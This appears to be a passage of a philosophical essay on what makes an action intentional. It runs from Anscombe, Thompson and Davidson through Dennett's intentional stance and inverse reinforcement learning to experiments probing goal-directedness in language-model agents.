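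But her intention is the same in both versions. Whether "she is making tea" is true depends on the snow and on next door's cupboard, about which she may know nothing, but her purpose in filling the kettle does not depend on them. If the phrase is used more loosely, as people do, to mean that she is doing things in order to have tea, then its truth depends on her view of what she is doing, which the coherence account was supposed to do without. Even the looser use has limits. Thomas Hobbes spent years drawing lines in order to square the circle with ruler and compasses, but he was never squaring it, because the task is impossible, as mathematicians later proved.

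The naive theorist can appeal to trying. Thompson counts "try", along with "intend" and "want", among the verbs that present an action as incomplete. A coherence theorist might say that the woman is trying to make tea if she is doing what would, in better circumstances, be part of making it. But filling a kettle would also be part of filling a hot-water bottle. Small asks what makes the steps someone has taken the beginning of one action when they could equally have begun another. Although he builds on Thompson's work, he thinks the obvious answer is the person's intention.

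Preparation raises a different difficulty. A woman buying oranges on Friday may explain, "I'm making marmalade on Sunday." Thompson cites such anticipatory uses of the progressive as evidence that the boundary between acting and intending is thin. But if she died on Saturday, we would say that she had been going to make marmalade, not that she had been making it. Buying the oranges is a means to making marmalade but not yet part of it. A coherence account can use this relation if it allows means as well as parts, and if something can be a means to an action that does not exist yet and may never exist.

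In the last case, the woman is in her armchair at three o'clock and intends to make tea at four. Thompson points out that an action can continue through a pause. We can say that a man taking a nap is organising the peasants, because he has already begun and will presumably go back to it when he wakes up. But the woman has not begun to make tea. We can say that she is *going to* make it, but this doesn't amount to an intention by itself, because she may also be going to burn her tongue, which she doesn't intend to do. When we say that a tree is going to fall, we usually have in mind something about its present condition, such as its rotten roots. If her going to make tea is similar, something about her present condition makes it true.

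Small had earlier suggested that an intention for the future has the structure of an action in prospect, which the agent represents in her thought. This is a large concession for a coherence theorist, but *Disjunctivism about Intending* argues that it isn't enough. Levy intends to take a sabbatical abroad in three years. He knows that colleagues have done it, but has no idea what arrangements he would need to make, and can put off finding out. His intention may be no more than an entry in a mental diary. It seems possible to intend something in this way, at least for a while, without any structure of means and ends even in the agent's thought.

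### Slips

Slips differ from all these cases because nothing outside the agent goes wrong, and she departs from her own intention. Suppose the woman boils the water for tea but, thinking about her lodger, spoons coffee into the pot. Her actions so far fit together perfectly as making coffee. If her intention consisted in that fit, she would intend to make coffee and would have made no mistake.

Thompson could reply, surely rightly, that she is making tea and has taken a false step, as someone walking to school may take a wrong turning and still be walking to school. But we can call the coffee a false step in making tea, rather than a correct step in making coffee, only if we already know which she is making. Her movements fit making coffee better. Often she will notice and empty the pot, which settles the question. If the telephone rings and she never comes back, it was still a slip, but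 nothing she did shows this, whereas Anscombe's shopper had the word "butter" on his list as evidence of what he meant to buy.

Candace Vogler, another follower of Anscombe, proposes a standard of rationality that comes from the action itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a step is rational if it leads towards the point where the action ends, so a cook who goes on chopping nuts after the salad is finished acts irrationally. This standard explains why some steps are mistakes, but we can't use it to tell which action the steps belong to.

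### Botched actions and tadpoles

Levy rejects the third step of the failure objection, which assumes that successful and failed actions must have a state of mind in common. He proposes that someone has an intention *in acting* to make tea if she is either making tea intentionally or performing some kind of botched intentional tea-making. On his view, no shared state of intending underlies the two cases. We understand the botched case as falling short of the successful one, just as we have to know what a working clock is to understand what a broken one is.

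An opponent may point to a blindfolded man who tries to raise his arm without knowing it is paralysed. For a moment, his experience may be no different from that of someone whose arm goes up. Levy replies that we individuate intentions by what they do, not how they feel, and that success and failure normally have different consequences. Someone whose attempt is going badly tries again, changes her method or gives up. The paralysed man does none of this only because the example removes every sign of failure. Levy thinks we can learn little about ordinary action from such an unusual case. A defender of the shared state can answer that a single intention would produce these different reactions in different circumstances, since it includes a readiness to try again if the first attempt fails.

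Levy answers that the action sometimes explains more than the intention does. A chief executive is interviewing candidates because she is expanding her business. If she only intended to expand it and her strategy was stalling, she might hesitate to hire anyone. So the interviews are more likely given that she is expanding the business than given that she intends to. Adding to her intention the fact that the business is expanding doesn't help, because news of a failed plan might have provoked a hostile takeover that expanded it. The example shows that a naive explanation can be the better one. But interviewing staff is part of expanding a business, so it isn't surprising that interviewing goes with expanding more reliably than with intending to expand.

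None of this is enough for a coherence theory of intention. Levy treats intentional action as basic and doesn't try to explain it by how its parts fit together. He also says little about what botched actions have in common, so his account leaves open whether the woman with the coffee is botching tea or successfully making coffee. And he accepts that an intention about the future is a state of mind, in virtue of which a person will either do the thing or botch it if the state lasts until the time comes.

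Devlin Russell's comparison with tadpoles handles some failures better than the imperfective does. A tadpole is an immature frog even if a heron eats it or a defect would always have prevented it from growing up. An immature action could likewise exist even if it had no chance of maturing, which would account for the woman who is snowed in. But the doomed tadpole's body and parentage make it a young frog. For Russell, what makes something an immature action is that the agent is exercising know-how in some preparatory step, which may be mental. Hobbes and Levy don't meet this condition. Hobbes did not know how to square the circle, since nobody could, and Levy, whose sabbatical is three years away, has not taken a step and doesn't know what the steps are.

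### Explaining action by action

Anton Ford, in "Action and Generality" (2011), questions the attempt to break intentional action down into simpler components. He holds that intentional action is the essential form of action and that unintentional action should be understood by reference to it. Levy, who has doubts about the argument, borrows Ford's comparison with a hand: to explain what a hand is, we begin with a healthy one, not a deformed one. On this view, philosophers who ask what must be added to a mere doing to make it intentional are starting from the defective case. This counts equally against Davidson and a full coherence account, since both try to say what turns a doing into an intentional one.

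Naive explanations explain one action by another. Bianchin objects that an explanation of action should not use the notion of action, and suggests that Thompson is inviting us to redescribe actions rather than explain them. This objection is fair if the aim is to say what action is. It is less fair as a criticism of everyday explanations, since a cook who says he is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette does tell us something.

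Bianchin also denies that Thompson's explanations are the naive ones. Someone who writes a sentence because he is writing a paper has the paper in mind, remembers what he has written and thinks about what comes next. Bianchin argues that it is natural, from the writer's own point of view, to describe this in terms of plans and intentions, and that doing so takes no special theory. Deliberation poses a further problem. When Aristotle's man reasons his way to eating the dry food, we can ask whether his conclusion follows from his premises. Bianchin thinks this question makes sense only if the man has attitudes towards propositions, since the relation of part to whole does not supply any premises.

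His main claim is that a theory of intentional action has to include the agent's representation of her goal. He contrasts a person walking down the street to get to school with a missile turning left because it is going to hit its target. Going to school can motivate the walker only because she represents it as her goal. But a guided missile may also carry a representation of its target, and few people would say that it turns left intentionally.

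## Recovering goals from behaviour: Dennett's stance and the formal results

A pilot chased by a guided missile should treat it as if it wanted to hit her. She can then expect it to turn left when she does, without knowing how it works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. We work out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and wants.

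*Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) contrasts this with the design stance, which we usually take towards a toaster. We expect it to brown the bread because that is what toasters are for, and we don't need to attribute beliefs to it. The design stance is less useful against a complicated opponent. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played the program AlphaGo in 2016, he could not predict its moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational player who wanted to win would do.

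Dennett held that if ascribing beliefs and desires to a system lets us reliably predict a great deal of what it does, then the system really has them, and there is nothing more to having them. This is interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs, desires and intentions is to behave in ways best explained and predicted by ascribing them.

### Bars, gliders and intentions

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answers the suspicion that this makes beliefs and desires a convenient fiction by asking when a pattern is real. He considers pictures of black and white bars to which a computer has added varying amounts of random noise. We could send someone such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, or by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. If the second message is shorter, Dennett thinks, the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

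His other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. An observer who knows about gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating the state of every cell. A large enough arrangement of cells could play chess, and the quickest way to predict its moves would be to work out which moves are good. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind. Describing someone in terms of them leaves out almost everything happening in her body and is sometimes wrong, but it predicts her behaviour far better than chance.

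Interpretationism therefore keeps mental states, unlike the coherence account, but doesn't require a separate inner state for each belief or intention. It also relies on a different sort of pattern. A coherence theorist explains why the woman is filling the kettle by saying that this is part of making tea. An interpretationist assumes that she is more or less rational and ascribes a whole set of wants, beliefs and intentions to her at once, based on a pattern that includes what she *would* do as well as what she does.

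This makes both of the standard objections easier to answer. When the woman steams her lodger's letter, an interpretationist can ascribe to her the belief that steam softens gum, even if no one has opened a letter this way before. If the lodger has used a glue that steam does not affect, the interpretationist can still use that belief to predict that she will hold the envelope over the spout. If she is in her armchair at three o'clock, ascribing to her an intention to make tea at four lets the interpretationist predict that she will get up at four and that she would turn down an invitation to go out at ten to four. But if she died at half past three, only facts about what she would have done could make the ascription true, and those facts need explaining, as they did for the heir who poisoned Charles.

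Dennett also accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict someone's behaviour equally well, and that there might then be no further fact about which set she had. If pity and greed predicted the same behaviour from the heir in every possible situation, an interpretationist would have to say that there was no fact about which was his real motive. The two motives would rarely match so exactly, which makes this conclusion less shocking than it sounds.

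### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains the best-known objection. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone could say to it in a conversation of limited length. The machine talks like an intelligent person by looking up each reply, but Block thought that all the intelligence was the programmers'. Similarly, we could imagine a robot that makes tea by looking up every movement in an enormous table. It would do what the woman does, even when the milk ran out, but most people would hesitate to say that it intended to make tea.

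Dennett usually replied that such a machine could not exist, since the table would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. This is a good reason not to expect one in practice, but a weaker defence of a claim about what having an intention *is*, because such a claim should hold for imaginary cases too.

A better reply is that internal differences do not matter in themselves. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that systems can look equally directed towards cheese while working in radically different ways. Two people can also both intend to make tea, though no two brains are exactly alike. So someone who uses Block's machine against interpretationism needs to explain why the difference between the machine and a person matters. One plausible answer is that the woman's desire for tea helps to explain many of her actions,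 whereas each entry in the table explains only one. An interpretationist could add a similar requirement, but it would be a condition on how the behaviour comes about, and so would bring interpretationism closer to the mental-state account.

### Two rooms off a corridor

Computer scientists have formulated the problem of finding someone's goal mathematically. Kautz's program could only rule plans in or out, but a program that uses probabilities can also estimate how likely each goal is.

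Suppose a woman is walking along a corridor. At the far end, the kitchen (A) is on the left and the study (B) is on the right. Each is six steps away, three along the corridor and three after the turning. We know she is going to one of them but not which, so each starts with a probability of 0.5.

To update these probabilities, we compare the total number of steps she would take to reach each room, including those she has already taken. While she is in the corridor, the total is six for both rooms, so the probabilities stay at 0.5. Then she takes one step to the left. She can still reach the kitchen in six steps altogether, but reaching the study would now take eight: the four she has already taken, one back to the turning and three more.

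We also need to assume how likely people are to take inefficient routes. A common assumption is that the likelihood of a route falls as e to the minus cost, where e is about 2.718 and the cost here is the number of steps. The probability that she is going to the kitchen is then

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

| What she has done | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Probability of A |
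|---|---|---|---|
| Walked along the corridor | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Taken one step to the left | 6 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Taken two steps to the left | 6 | 10 | 0.98 |

(If the rooms were not equally far away to begin with, we should count only the extra steps beyond the shortest route, or the more distant room would look unlikely just for being distant.)

The answer depends on three assumptions. The first is that the list of candidate goals is complete. If she is going to straighten a picture just to the left of the turning, the calculation will still give the kitchen a probability of 0.88. The second is that we know how much effort she thinks each route takes. If she is a guest and thinks the study is on the left, the same step is evidence that she is going to the study. The third is that she is nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences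 of irrational agents*, call this assumption noisy rationality, meaning that people usually choose better options over worse ones and their mistakes are random. They note that the inference goes wrong when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake.

The figure of 0.5 for the corridor describes what an observer knows. The woman may have decided to go to the kitchen before she stood up, though her steps so far fit both journeys equally well.

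### Many rewards, one policy

Often we want to work out what someone is after without a list of candidate goals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied this problem for agents that behave perfectly. Their setting has a set of states, the actions available and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the optimal policies are those that collect the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function from an optimal policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for an optimal policy.

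Many reward functions fit any given policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem, which is that a policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Pπ and Pa are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies rewards for each step of delay. The expression (I − γPπ)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to an agent who follows the policy. The condition therefore means that no other action would lead, on average, to states of higher value than the policy does.

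If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and any policy meets the condition, so an agent that cares about nothing could have produced whatever behaviour we observed. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents rather than dollars. They call these cases representational unidentifiability, which observing more behaviour cannot remove.

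They distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, which arises because we have seen the agent in only one environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen its route. If we move the walls, we may find that the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. We have then learned that it values y, and something about how much.

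Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment in any way needs few experiments. She first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering it choices between pairs of states. Then, for each remaining state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. She can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

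But the agent must always choose optimally, and Amin and Singh call such a powerful experimenter unrealistic. They also tried a version where she could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. Choosing a series of informative mazes worked better, so intervention helps even when the experimenter's power is limited.

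### Succeeding at what one doesn't want

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show how much harder this makes it to recover people's goals from their behaviour. They imagine an observer who knows a person's policy π, which is what he would do in every situation, so further experiments could teach her nothing. She still has to divide the policy into a reward function R, which represents what he wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all his biases. The pair must satisfy p(R) = π.

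Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. On one interpretation, the woman wants tea and is good at getting what she wants. On the other, she wants to avoid tea but plans so perversely that she always takes sensible steps towards getting it. Both interpretations fit everything she does and would do and, if we count speech as behaviour, everything she would say.

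The second interpretation is absurd, but we can't reject it for being more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. Other bad interpretations are about as simple as any can be. For instance, we could say that the person wants nothing and that his planner produces this policy whatever he wants, or that the only thing he values at each moment is doing exactly what he does.

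They argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable interpretation would be longer than these, because it would have to include a detailed account of human error. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the correct interpretation had the shortest program.

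This is a severe form of underdetermination, which occurs when the same behaviour fits several incompatible ascriptions of goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that the behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of them.

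An interpretationist can accept this, because anyone who takes the intentional stance begins by assuming that people are mostly rational. But we can't assume that they always are. If the woman absent-mindedly spoons coffee into the teapot, we can say that she wanted tea and slipped, or that she wanted coffee and succeeded. If we always preferred the interpretation on which people succeed, we would never count anything as a slip. We have to allow for some mistakes, and her behaviour does not determine how many.

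A defender of the mental-state account may think we should now look inside the agent. The theorems concern only policies, so they do not rule this out, and looking inside would certainly distinguish Block's machine from a person. But it may not so easily show whether an agent is maximising a reward or minimising its negative. Suppose we open a machine and find that it always acts to keep a certain number low. We would naturally call the number a cost, but someone could call it a reward that the machine perversely minimises. We would reject that suggestion for the same reason that we think the woman wants tea.

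### Watering the plants

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to define the intention with which an agent acts. Their basic idea is that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would have been just as good for her had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Suppose that watering them also wets the path. If the path were certain to get wet anyway, she would still want to water the plants, because otherwise they would die. Wetting the path is therefore only a side effect.

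The definition also treats means as intended. A robot that needs beans to fetch coffee intends to get them, because it would skip that step if it were sure to have some. People sometimes act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. If Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, all three outcomes must be guaranteed before keeping the money is just as good. Ward and colleagues require the smallest set of outcomes that meets this condition, which excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

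Formally, they represent the situation as a diagram of causes and effects that includes the agent's decision and her utility, a number for how well things go for her. They compare the expected utility of her choice with that of an alternative, after fixing the relevant outcomes at the values her actual choice would have given them. The diagram represents the world as she believes it to be, which matters in a case they take from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car through nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

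The definition goes some way towards meeting Davidson's challenge. Suppose an heir poisons Charles to stop his pain. The heir would also like Charles's house, but not enough to kill for it. If the pain were going to stop anyway, he would do just as well not to give the poison, so by the definition he intends to stop the pain. If he were guaranteed the house but the pain would otherwise continue, he would still give the poison, so the definition correctly implies that he does not intend to get the house by it.

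The harder heir also acts out of pity, but would have killed for the house if Charles had been comfortable. He would put the poison down only if we guaranteed him the house as well as an end to Charles's pain. The definition therefore implies that he intends both, though we have supposed that only pity moved him. The definition depends on how much each outcome is worth to him, so it cannot represent a strong motive that he has but does not act on.

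Since we usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin does not seem to have been its aim. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it. By the behavioural test, this agent intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes that included getting the coin, as the test strictly requires, because this was not feasible. They also tried the test on a language model.

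Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The woman with the useless steam doesn't meet this condition, because she is wrong about the glue, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the behavioural test would identify her intention. Ward and colleagues also set aside intentions for the future, such as the one about tea at four. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures called agency and the intention quotient to help decide who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm.

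The behavioural version does not mention beliefs or desires, so it might appeal to a coherence theorist. But like Ryle's account of the soldier, it depends on what the agent would do in different circumstances.

### How much the mouse wants the cheese

All these methods assume that the agent has some goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it has a goal. They base it on Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals when doing so helps us predict behaviour.

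In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese on the left or the right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We first consider how a mouse that was after the cheese might behave at every level of competence, since it might pursue the cheese imperfectly. At each level, we assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. We then choose the level that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour and compare its predictions with pure guessing.

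The comparison scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse does, so better predictions score closer to zero. Guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8 and scores −0.50 on average. The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to the cheese. This goal-directedness is 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random.

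A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and note that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score. Doing so would in effect assume that an agent is trying to do well rather than badly, the sort of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

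The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In another experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area beside a cliff while wind blew it off course. As the researchers enlarged the area, the agent's score for that goal fell even though it still behaved optimally, because more policies would have done well. When the program instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area.

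MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. To use it, we have to choose what the system might be trying to affect. If we include the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, since it could want to do what it does. If we leave out what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places. They therefore describe the score as measuring the *evidence* for goal-directedness, and a low score does not show that a system has no goals. A high score doesn't show that a system acts intentionally either, since a good missile would get one.

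### Cheese, or something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with odd cases for the mouse measure. If there is no cheese, every policy does equally well at getting it, so they say that a wandering mouse is indistinguishable from one in pursuit. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases do little to undermine the measure, because the formula gives a score of zero when nothing the mouse does affects how well it achieves a goal, and that is the right score for a measure of evidence.

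In another of their arguments, two mice each have to guess what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This makes goals hard to measure, but it doesn't make them a matter of opinion, just as next month's weather is not a matter of opinion even though it is hard to forecast.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a second program to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly. This evidence is weak, because networks with very different weights can do the same thing. The test also did not use activations, the values a network computes as it works, which researchers can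 also examine when looking for goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument is about how finely we describe goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese in a maze may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may have learned to look only for something yellow. Each description may predict its behaviour in the maze equally well. Anscombe made a similar point when she said that actions are intentional only under a description, but unlike the mouse, the man pumping water in her example could say which description he was acting under. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a system fits the framework we use to describe it.

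We cannot tell from behaviour alone which framework to use, but a measurement can depend on a framework without being subjective. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we have chosen, there is a correct answer. Once we have specified the maze, the possible moves and the cheese, the mouse's score is likewise 0.19 whoever works it out. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions.

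Some of the competing descriptions are also better than others. An experimenter can test whether the mouse is after cheese or anything yellow by putting a lemon in the maze. There will always be finer distinctions to test, but if the mouse ignores the lemon, it was not just looking for something yellow.

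## Attributing intentions to language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

Experimenters can ask an agent built on a language model what it is trying to do, which they can't do with a mouse. They can also examine the model's internal activations while the agent works.

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. It becomes an agent when they let its output trigger actions, such as editing files or running programs, and feed the results back to it so that it can take another step. The term "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own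 process and tool use.

Evidence about a language-model agent's goals consists of its actions, the reasons it states and the activations inside its network. Researchers can compare an action with the stated reasons and activations that accompany it to see whether all three are consistent.

### A model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared an agent's moves with its activations. The agent, a fairly small OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid by moving up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The researchers gave it the whole grid as text, so it did not have to explore or remember anything. It tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from having no walls to being as complicated as a maze.

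On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% on grids without walls and 66.6% in the mazes.

A lower score on harder grids may show only that the agent is getting lost, so the researchers also changed the grids without making them harder. They reflected, rotated and transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. If the agent had just tended to drift towards one corner, rotating the grid should have revealed this.

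Adding a key to the grid made the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. In one version, the agent needed the key to open a door that blocked its way, and it reached the goal every time. Another version had the key but no door. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

When there is a door, a coherence theorist can say that the agent is fetching the key because it is going to the goal. Without a door, fetching the key does not help it reach the goal. It could be a slip, a second goal, or the result of something like a false belief that there is a door ahead. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from its training text that keys matter in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. Its moves do not show which explanation is right.

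### A map that can be wrong

The researchers studied the activations with probes, small programs that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations alone. Here the probes predicted whether each square of the grid contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The best result was 75.7% of squares correct, on the 11 by 11 grids. A simpler kind of probe reached only 39.1% on the same grids, which suggests that the model does not store the information in a simple form. The resulting maps were vague about walls and spread the agent and the goal over several squares, but the predicted position of each was, on average, less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

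The researchers then checked whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right if its map had been accurate. On average, 57.9% of them would have been. In these cases, the agent is like the man who goes upstairs for a camera that is in the cellar. Its moves make sense given where its map puts the goal, but not given the actual grid. If the result holds up, it supports the mental-state account, since we can see these mistakes as steps towards the goal only by looking at something inside the agent.

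However, the agent had only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. If the map guided the agent, its moves should also fit the map better than the real grid, but 82.5% were optimal on the map and about 87% on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they made the probe choose one square for the agent and another for the goal, although the map was blurred. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves fitted the map better than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

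### Reading a plan and changing it

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model had written any reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So before the agent had written or done anything, its activations carried some information about moves it would make several steps later.

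Whether such a state is an intention depends on what it does. According to the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams's paper "Intention-like representations in language models?" considers whether language models have internal representations that resemble intentions, as distinct from beliefs or degrees of confidence, and discusses features including planning and directive function. A state with a directive function is there to bring something about. In Anscombe's example, a shopper's list has this function, while the list kept by a detective following him only records what he buys.

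The five-move result is modest evidence of planning but much weaker evidence of a directive function, because probing does not distinguish a representation that guides action, like the shopper's list, from one that only describes it, like the detective's. The model might represent that its next move will be to the left without that representation helping to produce the move.

To find out whether an internal state affects an action, researchers have to change the state and see whether the action changes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that decoding information from activations provides only correlational evidence on its own. They contrast it with a study in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, which made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

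Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt of this kind. They moved the agent or the goal in a grid, then replaced some of the model's activations for the original grid with activations from the altered one. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing every layer's activations for the description of the grid is not very different from showing the model another grid. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had found the map did not change the move. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the causal link remains to be established. This matters for Davidson's challenge because a mental-state theorist needs a state that produces the action, and a state that probes can read may only accompany it.

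### Fifty broken servers

An agent can reach a square on a grid in a few dozen steps at most. People also want to know whether agents keep to a goal during longer tasks. Lassiter and Bent treat this as part of "temporal coherence", a system's ability to keep its memory, context and intent logically consistent.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, tested an agent's persistence as part of an argument about the law. They told the agent to build a working server with a login system, then set up four kinds of problem: missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and settings that became corrupted halfway through. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different task. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and instead tried other methods, sometimes rewriting the program in another language. It succeeded most often when it faced all four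 problems at once. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs were hopeless, so the agent started again with a new design.

This is the sort of search for means that Bratman expects of an intention. Some of the failed trials are also relevant to the failure objection. In these, the agent wrote a complete program that met the requirements, but the faults the researchers had introduced kept it from running. Like the woman who is snowed in without tea, the agent could not have finished, but it is natural to say that it was trying to build a server. Gervais and Nay note that in criminal law too, someone may have a purpose that circumstances make impossible to achieve.

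The experiment is less informative about whether the agent had a lasting intention. The faults obstructed the agent's goal but did not present a competing one. A language model also receives the earlier text again at each step, normally including its instructions, so it may stay on task by rereading them, without needing to retain the goal in any other way. Fifty trials without a change of goal are also statistically compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 6%.

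### Beliefs with too few desires

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are confident that language models represent the world. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation, such as that a state carries information about something and affects what the system does. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A probe predicted from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

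Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about desires and intentions, which require stable dispositions to act. Coding agents are good candidates, because they divide a task into parts, write out a plan, follow it, and change it when a test fails. But they mention several complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts from a blank slate, and, as Raphaël Millière has argued, current methods of training models to behave well produce shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt.

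It does not seem to matter much that users supply the agent's goals. Ryle's soldier fixes his bayonet because the sergeant tells him to, and he still does it intentionally. Starting without memory of earlier sessions limits how far ahead an agent can intend to do something, but an intention to make tea at four needs to last only an hour. Sensitivity to wording is a greater problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slightly different request would have led the agent to pursue a different goal, saying that it intends to repair the program does little to predict what it will do.

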